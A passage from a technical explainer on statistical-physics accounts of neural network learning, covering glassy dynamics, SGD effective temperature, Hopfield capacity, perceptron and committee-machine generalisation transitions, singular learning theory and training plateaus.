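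It isn't obvious which regime is the better guide to large language models. They have very many weights, but they don't reach zero loss on the huge amount of text they train on, because the next word is rarely certain.

### Heating a trained network

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, compared networks with structural glasses such as window glass, whose atoms are disordered in space. They trained about 10,000 fully connected networks to distinguish even from odd digits in images reduced to ten numbers each. The networks had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. For 60,000 images, the jamming transition came at about 0.18 weights per image, or roughly 11,000 weights. Smaller networks ended with a loss of around 0.01, while larger ones could reach about $10^{-10}$, though not from every starting point.

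The researchers found another transition when they varied the strength of a penalty on large weights. The landscape had a single minimum, with every weight at zero, when the penalty was strong, and many minima when it was weaker. Each network's final loss changed sharply at some value of the penalty. This abrupt change is between training runs with different penalties, and does not imply a jump during any one run.

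Kerr Winter and Janssen first used SGD to bring each network into a low region of the landscape. They then looked for glassy motion under Langevin dynamics, because SGD's noise is so unlike thermal noise and they could set the Langevin temperature exactly. They measured the share of weights that had moved less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ since the waiting time.

In a glass, the time this share takes to fall grows without limit as the temperature approaches a value above zero. This did not happen in the networks. At high temperature, the time was proportional to $1/T$, as it would be if the weights wandered freely. At lower temperatures, it stopped depending on temperature in under-parameterised networks and those with a weight penalty, because the slope of the loss moved the weights more than the noise did. Over-parameterised networks, which can fit every example, followed the $1/T$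 rule at every temperature tested above zero.

The networks also showed no caging. In a glass, each atom's neighbours hold it in place for a while, which causes a plateau in the displacement. The networks' curves had a small plateau at low temperature, but it remained at zero temperature, so it did not come from weights being trapped until heat freed them. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the basins of a network's loss have no typical size and may be very long in some directions.

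Some of their other measurements did resemble a glass. At low temperature, the weights separated into a mobile group and a sluggish one. The share of weights that had not moved far fell with time as $t^{-0.48}$, close to the exponent of $-0.5$ in a simplified theory of structural glasses. But this agreement is weak evidence, because weights that wander independently give the same exponent. If $D$ is their rate of diffusion, the share still within $\varepsilon$ of the start is

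$$Q(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{4Dt}}\right)\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi Dt}}$$

at long times, which falls as $t^{-0.5}$ without any glass.

At low temperature, the under-parameterised networks and those with a weight penalty also aged, but the waiting times ranged only from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, which is too narrow to establish how the slowdown depends on age. Over-parameterised networks never aged in these experiments, although they had in those of Baity-Jesi and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw ageing while the loss was falling and found that it stopped at the flat bottom of the loss landscape, which the networks had already reached when Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring.

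Neither study included a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Kerr Winter and Janssen also did not increase the number of weights and examples together, so they did not test whether the transitions become steeper with size, as true phase transitions would.

### Learning rate as temperature

Ordinary training has no temperature setting, but choosing examples at random adds noise that has a similar effect. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, defined an effective temperature as the learning rate divided by the batch size, the number of examples per update. Raising the learning rate amplifies the noise, while a larger batch reduces it by averaging over more examples. A learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 100 has the same effective temperature as 0.2 with batches of 200.

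They mapped how training depends on this temperature and on the spread of the initial weights. Their student network had three inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and one output. It learned from a teacher network of the same shape. Its outer layers already had the teacher's weights, so it had to learn only the 512 weights between the hidden layers. They trained 100 students for each setting, each with a different teacher.

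| Phase | Conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | low temperature, small initial weights | the student approached the teacher, with test losses down to about $10^{-7}$ |
| Noisy | high temperature | fluctuations kept the student from converging |
| Jammed | low temperature, large initial weights | the student changed very slowly and learned poorly |

Park and colleagues use "jamming" for a different effect from the transition that Geiger and colleagues studied. It occurs because the neurons in Park and colleagues' networks have outputs limited to between −1 and +1. Large initial weights push the outputs close to these limits, where changing a weight has almost no effect. A network can get stuck this way even if it has more than enough weights to fit its data.

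With small initial weights, the final loss rose steeply at an effective temperature of about 1. Park and colleagues compare this to a phase transition in a finite system, but they tested only one size of network. They also kept the batch size at 4 and varied only the learning rate, so they did not test whether the ratio of the two is what matters.

Each point on the diagram represents the end of a run with a fixed learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which amounts to cooling the network. A run could therefore cross from the noisy phase into the ordered one, but Park and colleagues' experiments do not show whether it would then start to learn suddenly or gradually.

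## Can what a network has learned jump when data are added?

Adding training examples changes the loss landscape and therefore which weights fit best. In several solvable models, the best state jumps at a critical amount of data, and the error drops. But an algorithm already in the old state usually stays there until even more data remove the barrier around it. The jump also depends on the type of network and the rule it has to learn.

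### A memory that fails all at once

Storing one more pattern in a Hopfield network of $N$ neurons changes each coupling by only $1/N$, but with too many patterns recall fails. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how well such a network recalls $\alpha N$ random patterns when $N$ is very large. They measured recall by the overlap $m$ between a stored pattern and the state into which the network settles. At zero temperature it obeys

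$$m=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right)$$

The pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct state with strength $m$. The other patterns add random noise of typical size $\sqrt{\alpha r}$. The factor $r$ would be 1 if recall were perfect, and it grows as more neurons are in the wrong state.

At 0.138 patterns per neuron, a perfectly recalled pattern would produce a signal of 1 against noise of 0.37, enough to put 0.4% of the neurons in the wrong state. But each wrong neuron weakens the signal and increases the noise, which causes more errors. This feedback stops at an overlap of 0.967, with fewer than 2% of the neurons wrong. With slightly more patterns it doesn't stop, and the only remaining solution is an overlap of zero. Since all the patterns are statistically alike, the network loses all of them together.

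The network fails at its spinodal, which lies beyond its equilibrium transition. Amit and colleagues found that the recalled states have the lowest energy only below 0.051 patterns per neuron. Above that, spin-glass states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy. A network of 1,000 neurons that stores 100 patterns is therefore well past its equilibrium transition. It still recalls a pattern if it starts close to one, because barriers proportional to the number of neurons keep it from moving to the lower-energy states.

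These numbers assume that each phase is a single undivided state. Amit and colleagues expected a more exact treatment to raise both thresholds slightly. They also noted that some states resembling a pattern may survive above 0.138 if there is no thermal noise.

This supports Gwern's view in one respect, because a small change in the weights can ruin what the network computes. But this effect occurs only near the threshold, and only in a network that computes by settling into a state.

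### A perceptron that suddenly finds the rule

The simplest network that learns a rule from examples is the perceptron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers yes or no according to the sign. In a teacher-student model, a student perceptron learns from random inputs and a teacher perceptron's answers to them. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, studied the case in which both perceptrons have $N$ weights, each +1 or −1. Training flips the student's weights at random, favouring flips that reduce the number of training errors, and the distribution of the weights eventually reaches the Gibbs measure at some temperature $T$.

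Let $R$ be the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's. The two disagree on an input if it falls between their dividing planes, so the student's error on new examples is the angle between the two lists of weights divided by $\pi$:

$$\varepsilon(R)=\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}$$

It is 50% at $R=0$ and zero at $R=1$. Against this error works the number of available students. An overlap of $R$ means that a share $z=(1-R)/2$ of the weights is wrong, and the number of ways to choose those weights is about $e^{Ns(R)}$, with

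$$s(R)=-z\ln z-(1-z)\ln(1-z)$$

There is only one perfect student but an enormous number of mediocre ones.

The calculation is easiest at high temperature, where the student tolerates many mistakes but sees so many examples that its error on them equals its error on new ones. The only quantity that matters is then $a$, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature, and equilibrium is at the lowest value of

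$$f(R)=a\,\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}-s(R)$$

The perfect student always has $f=0$. To find the other candidates, set the slope of $f$ to zero, which gives

$$a=\pi\sqrt{1-R^2}\;\operatorname{arctanh}R$$

As $R$ increases from 0, the right-hand side rises to 2.08 at $R\approx0.83$ and then falls back to zero, so two values of $R$ solve the equation for any $a$ below 2.08. The smaller is the poor state, which is a minimum, and the larger is the top of the barrier that separates it from the perfect student.

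| $a$ | Overlap of the poor state | Its error | Its free energy, $f$ | Barrier out of it, per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 39% | −0.245 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% | −0.062 | 0.10 |
| 1.7 | 0.58 | 30% | 0.001 | 0.054 |
| 1.9 | 0.67 | 26% | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 24% | 0.083 | 0.005 |

Just below $a=1.7$, the free energy of the poor state crosses zero. There the equilibrium overlap jumps from about 0.58 to 1, and the error drops from 30% to zero. The survey *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) compares this to a first-order transition in a solid.

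The perfect student is separate from all others because even one wrong weight adds disproportionately to the error. With 10,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight errs on 0.64% of new examples, and a student with 100 wrong weights errs on 6.4%, only ten times as many. As a student approaches the rule, each corrected weight therefore reduces the error only slightly until few wrong weights remain, while the number of possible students with the same number of wrong weights shrinks throughout.

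### What the student does at the transition

A student in the poor state does not jump at $a=1.7$. With 1,000 weights, the top of the barrier is less probable than the poor state by a factor of about $e^{54}$, or more than $10^{23}$, so the student will not cross it in any realistic training time. More data lower the barrier. At $a=2.0$ the factor is only about 200, and this student would probably escape. A student with a million weights would stay in the poor state until $a$ is very close to 2.08, where that state disappears. By then its error has fallen to 19%, so a large network trained in this way drops from 19% error to zero, rather than from 30% as in equilibrium, and needs about a fifth more data to do so.

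Removing the added data would not return the network to the poor state. The perfect student is a local minimum for every positive $a$, so a large network that has found the rule keeps it. At $a=1.5$, for example, the same network on the same data can have 33% error or none, depending on its history.

The change also takes more than one update. A student with an overlap of 0.83 has 8.5% of its weights wrong, so with 1,000 weights it must flip at least 85, one at a time, to match the teacher.

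Even at equilibrium, a single example has little effect. In the poor state the student fails about 30% of new examples, and each failure multiplies that state's probability relative to the perfect state by $e^{-1/T}$. A new example therefore multiplies the odds of the perfect state by about $e^{0.3/T}$ on average, which is a 3% increase at $T=10$. Raising the probability of the perfect state from 1% to 99% at this temperature takes about 300 examples, however large the network is. If the network has a million weights, these 300 come after nearly 17 million others. The drop in error would therefore look vertical on a plot against the size of the training set, even though it is spread over hundreds of examples.

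### Students that fit every example

At zero temperature, equilibrium contains only students that answer every training example correctly, if there are any. In 1990 Géza Györgyi used the replica method, physicists' non-rigorous way to average over random training sets, and found that the transition still occurs in this case, at about 1.245 examples per weight. The same year, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung's *Learning from examples in large neural networks* described a range of training-set sizes in which perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin glass, where a student that fails to find the rule gets stuck.

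The calculated point at which the poor, glassy state disappears, called the spinodal, depends on the approximation. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) puts it at 1.492 examples per weight, assuming that the poor state is undivided. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre allowed the state to break up into many separate states, as glasses do, and obtained 1.67, correcting an earlier value of 1.63 by Seung and colleagues.

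Mathematicians reached the transition by counting. A student with error $\varepsilon$ answers $\alpha N$ independent examples correctly with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha N}$. The expected number of flawless students with overlap $R$ is therefore about

$$e^{N[s(R)+\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon(R))]}$$

If the exponent is negative for every $R$ below 1, then almost certainly only the teacher's own weights fit all the examples. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, by Baum and Lyuu, gave the first rigorous proof of this in 1991, for 2.08 examples per weight. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, by Lyuu and Rivin, lowered the number to 1.448. At 1.448, the last wrong students to disappear from the count have an overlap $R$ of about 0.7.

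The count gives a higher threshold than Györgyi's because it averages over training sets. Between 1.245 and 1.448 examples per weight, a typical training set admits no wrong students, but a few admit so many that they dominate the average. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues report in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that exhaustive computer searches of perceptrons with up to 32 weights agree with the lower value.

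Such proofs don't show how to find a student that fits every example. Above 1.448 examples per weight, any algorithm that fits them all has found the teacher, but an algorithm trapped in a spin-glass state gets some training examples wrong, so the theorem does not apply to it. Haussler and colleagues also caution that a sudden drop in their upper bound on the error need not mean a sudden drop in any learner's error.

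### Rules that remove the jump

Continuous weights remove the jump in a single-layer network whose training error is smooth. According to Sompolinsky and colleagues, the network's error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Real networks have effectively continuous weights, so the ±1 perceptron is a poor guide to whether they jump.

Noise can also remove the jump. Sporre gave the teacher more inputs than the student, so part of every answer was effectively random for the student. When the teacher had 0.2% more inputs, the zero-temperature jump still occurred, at 1.29 examples per weight, but it no longer led to a perfect student. With about 1% more inputs, the jump vanished and the error fell smoothly. At that level, even the best possible student errs on about 3% of new examples, less than the noise in many practical tasks. At high temperature, the jump persisted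 until the teacher had about 7% more inputs.

But not every kind of noise has this effect. Sporre also studied a network of several hidden perceptrons, each connected to its own part of the input, whose output is their majority vote. When the teacher had additional hidden perceptrons instead of additional inputs, the jump to the best possible student remained at every noise level.

Haussler and colleagues give an example in which the same learner jumps or doesn't, depending on the rule. It has to work out which of $N$ yes-or-no variables must all be "yes" for the answer to be "yes". Suppose that the answer is in fact always "yes", so none of them matters. In each random example about half of the variables are "no", and the learner can rule those out. The worst rule that still fits the data requires all the remaining variables. With a million variables to begin with:

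| Examples seen | Variables left, on average | Error of the worst rule that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 1 | around 50% |
| 24 | 0.06 | usually zero |

Each example halves the number of remaining variables, so progress is steady. Yet the error, plotted against the number of examples divided by $\log_2 N$, approaches a vertical step from 1 to 0 as $N$ grows. If the correct answer is instead always "no", the bound on the error falls slowly, without a step.

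### When hidden neurons divide the work

What a network with a hidden layer has learned can jump even if its weights are continuous. In a fully connected committee machine, every hidden neuron receives the whole input, and the output is their majority vote. A student committee can learn from a teacher committee of the same size. With few examples, the student's best state is unspecialised, in which each of its neurons resembles all the teacher's neurons equally, so the student learns only their average. Once there are enough examples, each student neuron specialises in imitating one teacher neuron.

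Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated the error of committee machines with many hidden neurons. The error levels off above zero when the number of examples is proportional only to the number of inputs. For instance, a committee with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden neurons would stay at this level through several thousand examples. The equilibrium error drops discontinuously once the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, which is 100,000 in this case. This happens with both binary and continuous weights.

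These calculations relied on the replica method, and mathematicians have since confirmed parts of them. Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for the lowest achievable error in single-layer networks (*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, 2017). Aubin, Maillard and colleagues then justified the approach for committee machines, under a technical assumption (*The committee machine*, 2018). They also adapted an efficient algorithm, approximate message passing, which repeatedly refines an estimate of each weight. In many settings it achieves the lowest possible error. In others, the examples contain enough information for a low error, but the algorithm doesn't reach it. Aubin and colleagues take this as a strong sign that no efficient algorithm can. If so, a metastable state would obstruct every practical training method, not only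 those that flip one weight at a time.

In 2025 Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to two-layer networks whose hidden layer grows in proportion to the input, trained on about as many examples as they have weights. They again found a discontinuous transition to specialisation, and warned that the better state might be hard for practical algorithms to find.

Whether specialisation begins with a jump depends on the type of neuron. In a soft committee machine, the hidden neurons' outputs are added instead of counted as votes. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) compared soft committees of ReLUs with those of sigmoidal neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. In all but the smallest sigmoidal networks, the transition to specialisation was discontinuous, and poorly performing states persisted alongside specialised ones even for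 very large training sets. With ReLUs, the transition was continuous for any number of hidden neurons.

*Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) confirms this and gives a formula for the critical size of the training set, measured relative to the size of the network:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}$$

where $\beta$ is one over the training temperature. The critical size is 6.9 at $\beta=1$, 1.2 at $\beta=10$ and 0.57 at zero temperature. Just beyond it, the student's neurons differ only slightly, and the difference grows from zero as more examples arrive. Adding a few examples then changes the equilibrium only a little.

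In the teacher-student models, the choice of neuron determines whether what the network has learned jumps as data are added. This clearly conflicts with the spin-glass model of Choromanska and colleagues, whose loss landscape barely changes when Baskerville and colleagues replace the ReLUs with other neurons. The teacher-student models are the better guide here because they contain a rule to learn, which the spin-glass model lacks.

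These results all describe equilibrium for a given number of examples. Specialisation can also occur during a single training run, though gradient descent may stall on a plateau first.

### Transitions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, extends this reasoning to models in which many different weights produce the same function, as in neural networks. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who expect sudden changes during training, draw on it. The theory concerns the posterior, the probability that Bayesian statistics assigns to each set of weights $w$ after $n$ examples. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$ times a factor for prior beliefs, where $L(w)$ is the average loss per example. It is a Gibbs measure with temperature $1/n$, so adding data lowers the temperature.

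For large $n$, the free energy of a region of weights around a low point of the loss is approximately

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\ln n+c$$

with a region-specific constant $c$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how complex the solution is: it is small if many nearby weights do almost as well, and in an ordinary statistical model it equals half the number of parameters. Since $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$, a simple solution with a higher loss can dominate the posterior at first and then give way to a more complex one with a lower loss.

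Chen and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their main network has 18 parameters and is trained to compress six features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the best arrangements the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the features well, while a hexagon represents all six.

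| | Loss, $L$ | Learning coefficient, $\lambda$ | Constant, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The two free energies are equal at about 600 examples. When the researchers drew samples from the posterior for different values of $n$, the hexagon overtook the pentagon near that number. This is good evidence that the formula works for a small network with a moderate amount of data.

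In a network this small, however, the transition is gradual. If only these two shapes compete, the formula gives the hexagon a share of 1% at about 330 examples and 99% at about 850. The constants also shift the crossing considerably. Without them, it would be at about 445 examples.

Chen and colleagues call this a Bayesian transition. A dynamical transition happens during training on a fixed dataset. SGD settles near one polygon, and the loss stays level for a while, then falls as the network moves to another polygon. One run went from one type of square to another and then to a pentagon. The number of examples did not change, so the theory's formula does not predict when such a move happens.

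The researchers proposed that every dynamical transition nevertheless has a "Bayesian antecedent", a transition in the posterior between the same two states at some value of $n$. If the constants are ignored, a Bayesian antecedent requires the loss to fall and the learning coefficient to rise. All the transitions they observed met this condition. They noted that the prediction is more reliable when the critical $n$ is large, since the formula holds only for large $n$.

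This was a fairly weak test, because even a process unrelated to the posterior would usually pass it. Descent lowers the loss anyway, and in this model most polygons with a lower loss also have a higher learning coefficient. A stricter test would compare the order in which SGD visits the polygons with the order in which they dominate the posterior as $n$ grows. The observed sequences were also compatible with that order, but they included only a few moves between polygons.

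The difference between the number of examples and training time is smaller for a language model, which usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so the number of examples it has trained on grows with every update. But SGD does not sample weights from the posterior, so it can lag behind the posterior, just as the perceptron student stays in the poor state from $a=1.7$ to $a=2.08$.

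## Why does gradient descent sometimes wait on a plateau and then improve quickly?

During training, the loss sometimes hardly changes for a long time and then drops within a small part of the run. Physicists can derive this behaviour from the gradient descent equations for several models that contain a rule to learn. In many of these models, a symmetry causes the plateau. At the start, the slope of the loss barely favours one solution over its mirror images, and a tiny difference has to grow before the network can improve. The smaller the difference, the more slowly it grows, so it can stay small for most of the run.

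### Hidden neurons that start out alike

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a soft committee machine, whose output is the sum of its hidden neurons' outputs, as it learned from a teacher of the same design. Every update used a fresh random example. Let $R_{in}$ be the overlap between the weights of student neuron $i$ and teacher neuron $n$, and $Q_{ik}$ the overlap between student neurons $i$ and $k$. With very many inputs, the randomness of single examples averages out and the overlaps follow smooth curves:

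$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i y_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i x_k\rangle+\eta\,\langle\delta_k x_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle$$

Here $\alpha$, the number of examples per input, acts as time, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $x_i$ and $y_n$ are the weighted sums that enter student neuron $i$ and teacher neuron $n$, and $\delta_i$ is the output error times the slope of student neuron $i$'s response. The brackets denote an average over all possible inputs. Three hidden neurons on each side give nine different $R$'s and six different $Q$'s, so 15 equations describe training however many inputs the network has, provided the number is large.

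The student first improves quickly, until it reaches the unspecialised state, in which its neurons are all alike. For a small learning rate, every $R$ is then about 0.26 and the error is about 0.020. That is 4% of the error of a student that always outputs zero, so most of the drop in error happens before the plateau. The error stays level for a long time, until the neurons specialise and the error falls to zero.

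The unspecialised state is a saddle. Suppose one student neuron happens to resemble the first teacher neuron slightly more than the other student neurons do. It then accounts for a little more of that teacher neuron's contribution, and the errors that remain push the other student neurons towards the other two teacher neurons. This strengthens the original difference. Near the plateau the difference grows exponentially, and with $K$ hidden neurons it multiplies by $e\approx2.7$ whenever $\alpha$ increases by $\tau/\eta$, where

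$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}$$

For three neurons, $\tau$ is about 21.7. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference therefore takes 217 examples per input to grow by a factor of $e$. In a network with 1,000 inputs, that is 217,000 updates.

The length of the plateau depends on how alike the neurons are at the start. Random weights give overlaps of about $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ inputs, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs, but Saad and Solla started with student-teacher overlaps below $10^{-12}$. A difference of $10^{-12}$ between neurons has to grow by a factor of $e$ about 25 times to reach 0.1, while a difference of 0.03 has to grow by that factor roughly once. Random weights would give overlaps as small as theirs only in a network with around $10^{24}$ inputs, so their plots show a longer plateau than a network of ordinary size would have.

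*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) also reports that the plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the spread in the initial overlaps. The students in that study had more hidden neurons than the teacher, and the plateau lengthened in proportion to the number of hidden neurons in the student. The training algorithm also affects the plateau's length. In *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, Vicente and Caticha derived an update rule that lowers the error as much as possible with each example. In their simulations, this rule produced far shorter plateaus than ordinary gradient descent.

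Training a student on fresh examples at every update involves no fixed disorder, so this plateau is not a glassy effect. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) treats the case in which the student reuses a training set whose size is proportional to the number of inputs. The learning dynamics then resemble those of a spin glass.

Escape can also be harder in equilibrium than in gradient descent. With very many hidden neurons, *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds that the unspecialised state remains a local minimum of the free energy however many examples the student has. The same state is unstable under gradient descent without thermal noise, which follows only the slope of the loss. But descent also takes longer to leave when there are more hidden neurons, because $\tau$ grows like $2\pi K$.

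### Two cases with a starting overlap of 0.001

One overlap is enough to compare the length of the wait with that of the improvement. Let $m$ be the overlap between a student's weights and the rule's. In a network with a million weights, a random start typically gives an $m$ of about 0.001 in size. Take it to be positive, and suppose that it grows according to

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=m(1-m)$$

The overlap $m$ grows exponentially at first and slows down as it approaches 1, so its plot is an S-shaped curve. It reaches one half after $\ln 999\approx6.9$ units of time and rises from 10% to 90% in $2\ln9\approx4.4$ units.

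A rule that gives a weaker first signal can lead to

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=m^2$$

Now $1/m$ falls by 1 in each unit of time. It starts at 1,000, so $m$ takes 990 units to reach 0.1 and only about 9 more to reach 0.9. (The equation ignores what happens as $m$ gets close to 1.)

| Growth law | Weights | Time until $m=0.1$ | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 | Rise as a share of the run up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
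| $m(1-m)$ | 1 million | 4.7 | 4.4 | 48% |
| $m(1-m)$ | 100 million | 7.0 | 4.4 | 39% |
| $m^2$ | 1 million | 990 | 8.9 | 0.9% |
| $m^2$ | 100 million | 9,990 | 8.9 | 0.09% |

Under the second law, the rise looks vertical on a plot of the whole run, and more so for a larger network, even though it takes the same time at any network size. It can still take many updates. If one unit of time is 10,000 updates, $m$ takes 89,000 updates to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and none raises it by more than 0.0001.

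The second law also makes the timing hard to predict. Starting $m$ at 0.002 instead of 0.001 shortens the wait until $m=0.1$ by only 0.7 units under $m(1-m)$, but under $m^2$ it cuts the wait from 990 units to 490. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights could therefore improve at very different times.

### How strong the first signal is

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* how the growth law follows from the rule. Their student has a vector of $N$ weights with fixed length and uses each example once. Its average loss, $\phi(m)$, depends only on the overlap $m$. The information exponent, $k$, is the order of the first nonzero derivative of $\phi$ at $m=0$. Near a random start, the slope of the loss is proportional to $m^{k-1}$, so $dm/dt$ is too. The law $m(1-m)$ corresponds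 to $k=2$ and the law $m^2$ to $k=3$.

The exponent is easy to find for a single neuron that learns from another neuron with the same activation function $f$, if the inputs are independent normal random numbers. The average loss is then

$$\phi(m)=2\sum_{j}u_j^2\,(1-m^j)+\text{const}$$

where $u_j$ measures how much of $f$ consists of the $j$-th Hermite polynomial. After the constant, the first three of these are proportional to $x$, $x^2-1$ and $x^3-3x$. The information exponent is the lowest $j$ above zero for which $u_j$ is not zero.

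| Activation function | $k$ | Examples needed, roughly | For 3,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid | 1 | $N$ | 3,000 |
| $x^2$ | 2 | $N\ln N$ | 24,000 |
| $x^3-3x$ | 3 | $N^2$ | 9 million |

These figures leave out constants and some further logarithms. A ReLU's output tends to increase with its input, so there is a clear slope at $m=0$ and the student has no plateau to cross. With $x^2$, reversing the sign of every weight leaves the output unchanged, so the slope at $m=0$ is zero. A small change to the function can greatly change the exponent. The function $x^3$ has an exponent of 1, but subtracting $3x$ removes the part that a linear function could detect and raises the exponent to 3.

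Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the student learns the rule if it sees enough examples, and that with far fewer its overlap stays near zero. When $k$ is 2 or more, the search for a noticeable overlap uses almost all the data. The descent that follows takes a number of updates proportional to $N$, whatever the rule. In their simulations with 3,000 weights, they used 90 million examples to learn $x^3-3x$ from random starts, and nearly all of them went into the search. When the student started at an overlap of 0.5 instead, 1.5 million examples were more than enough.

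In this set-up, a single update typically moves $m$ by at most about $1/N$. A student with a million weights therefore needs at least around 800,000 updates to raise $m$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each update uses one example, whereas developers train on large batches. If batches of 1,000 allowed steps 1,000 times as large, the same rise would take about 800 updates and could easily start and finish between two safety tests 5,000 updates apart.

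The improvement can also stop partway. Ben Arous and colleagues describe a student whose activation function differs from the teacher's, giving $\phi(m)=-m^2+m^4$ plus a constant. The student leaves the plateau, quickly reaches an overlap of 0.71 and then stays there for a very long time.

### Several plateaus in one run

A rule with several parts can produce several plateaus. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced a number called the leap to measure how far each part of a rule helps with the next. Take inputs $z_1,z_2,\dots$ that are each +1 or −1, and the rule

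$$z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$$

The input $z_1$ by itself is correlated with the answer, so a network can find it first. Once the network represents $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ contains only one unknown input, and once it also represents $z_2$, the same is true of $z_1z_2z_3$. The network never has to find more than one new input at a time, so the leap is 1. If the rule is $z_1z_2z_3$ alone, no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the answer. The network has to find all three together, so the leap is 3.

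Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training on $d$ inputs takes about $d^{\max(\text{leap},2)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, that is around a million steps for the staircase of three terms and a billion for the product alone. They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer learning certain functions of normally distributed inputs, under technical restrictions on how SGD runs. In their proof, the network stays near one saddle until it has found the next relevant inputs, then moves away and stays near another.

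So how suddenly a network learns the product $z_1z_2z_3$ depends on what else it has to learn. Removing the two easier terms from the training task would make the task look simpler, but the network would take much longer to learn the product.

### A rule hidden in a spin glass

Up to this point the plateaus have come from symmetry, without any glassy disorder. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, studied a model that has both. A learner has to recover a hidden direction from a noisy table of products of its coordinates in pairs and another of their products in groups of $p$. This is the spiked matrix-tensor model. The noise gives the loss the random energy of a spherical spin glass, and the hidden direction adds two terms:

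$$\ell=\text{glass energy}-\frac{m^2}{2\Delta_2}-\frac{m^p}{p\,\Delta_p}$$

Here $m$ is the overlap with the hidden direction, and $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_p$ are the noise variances in the two tables. A larger $1/\Delta_2$ means a stronger signal.

In a glass without a hidden rule, descent slows down as it nears the threshold energy, where the lowest eigenvalues of the Hessian just touch zero. A hidden rule lowers the curvature along one direction. If the signal is weak, this has no visible effect among the random curvatures. Above a critical strength, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and becomes negative, and its eigenvector partly aligns with the rule. Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Descent can then escape the states that had trapped it by moving along this eigenvector, towards the rule.

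Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that this happens when the noise $\Delta_2$ falls below

$$\Delta_2^{\mathrm{GF}}=\frac{-\Delta_p+\sqrt{\Delta_p^2+4(p-1)\Delta_p}}{2(p-1)}$$

For $p=3$ and $\Delta_3=1$ this is 0.5, so the critical signal strength is 2. They tracked the energy for signal strengths above and below this value. The growth times below follow from their formula for the separate eigenvalue.

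| Signal strength, $1/\Delta_2$ | What gradient descent does | Time for $m$ to grow by a factor of $e$ during the stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | stays near the threshold energy | no growth |
| 1.9 | stays near the threshold energy | no growth |
| 2.3 | stalls there, then finds the rule | 45 |
| 2.7 | stalls more briefly, then finds the rule | 10 |

At a strength of 2.3, the landscape still has exponentially many bad minima below the threshold energy. They don't trap gradient descent, because a random start lies outside all of their basins when $N$ is large. Descent reaches the threshold states first, and those become unstable at a lower strength than the deeper minima do. At 2.7 the bad minima have disappeared but descent still stalls, so a plateau doesn't imply that the landscape has traps.

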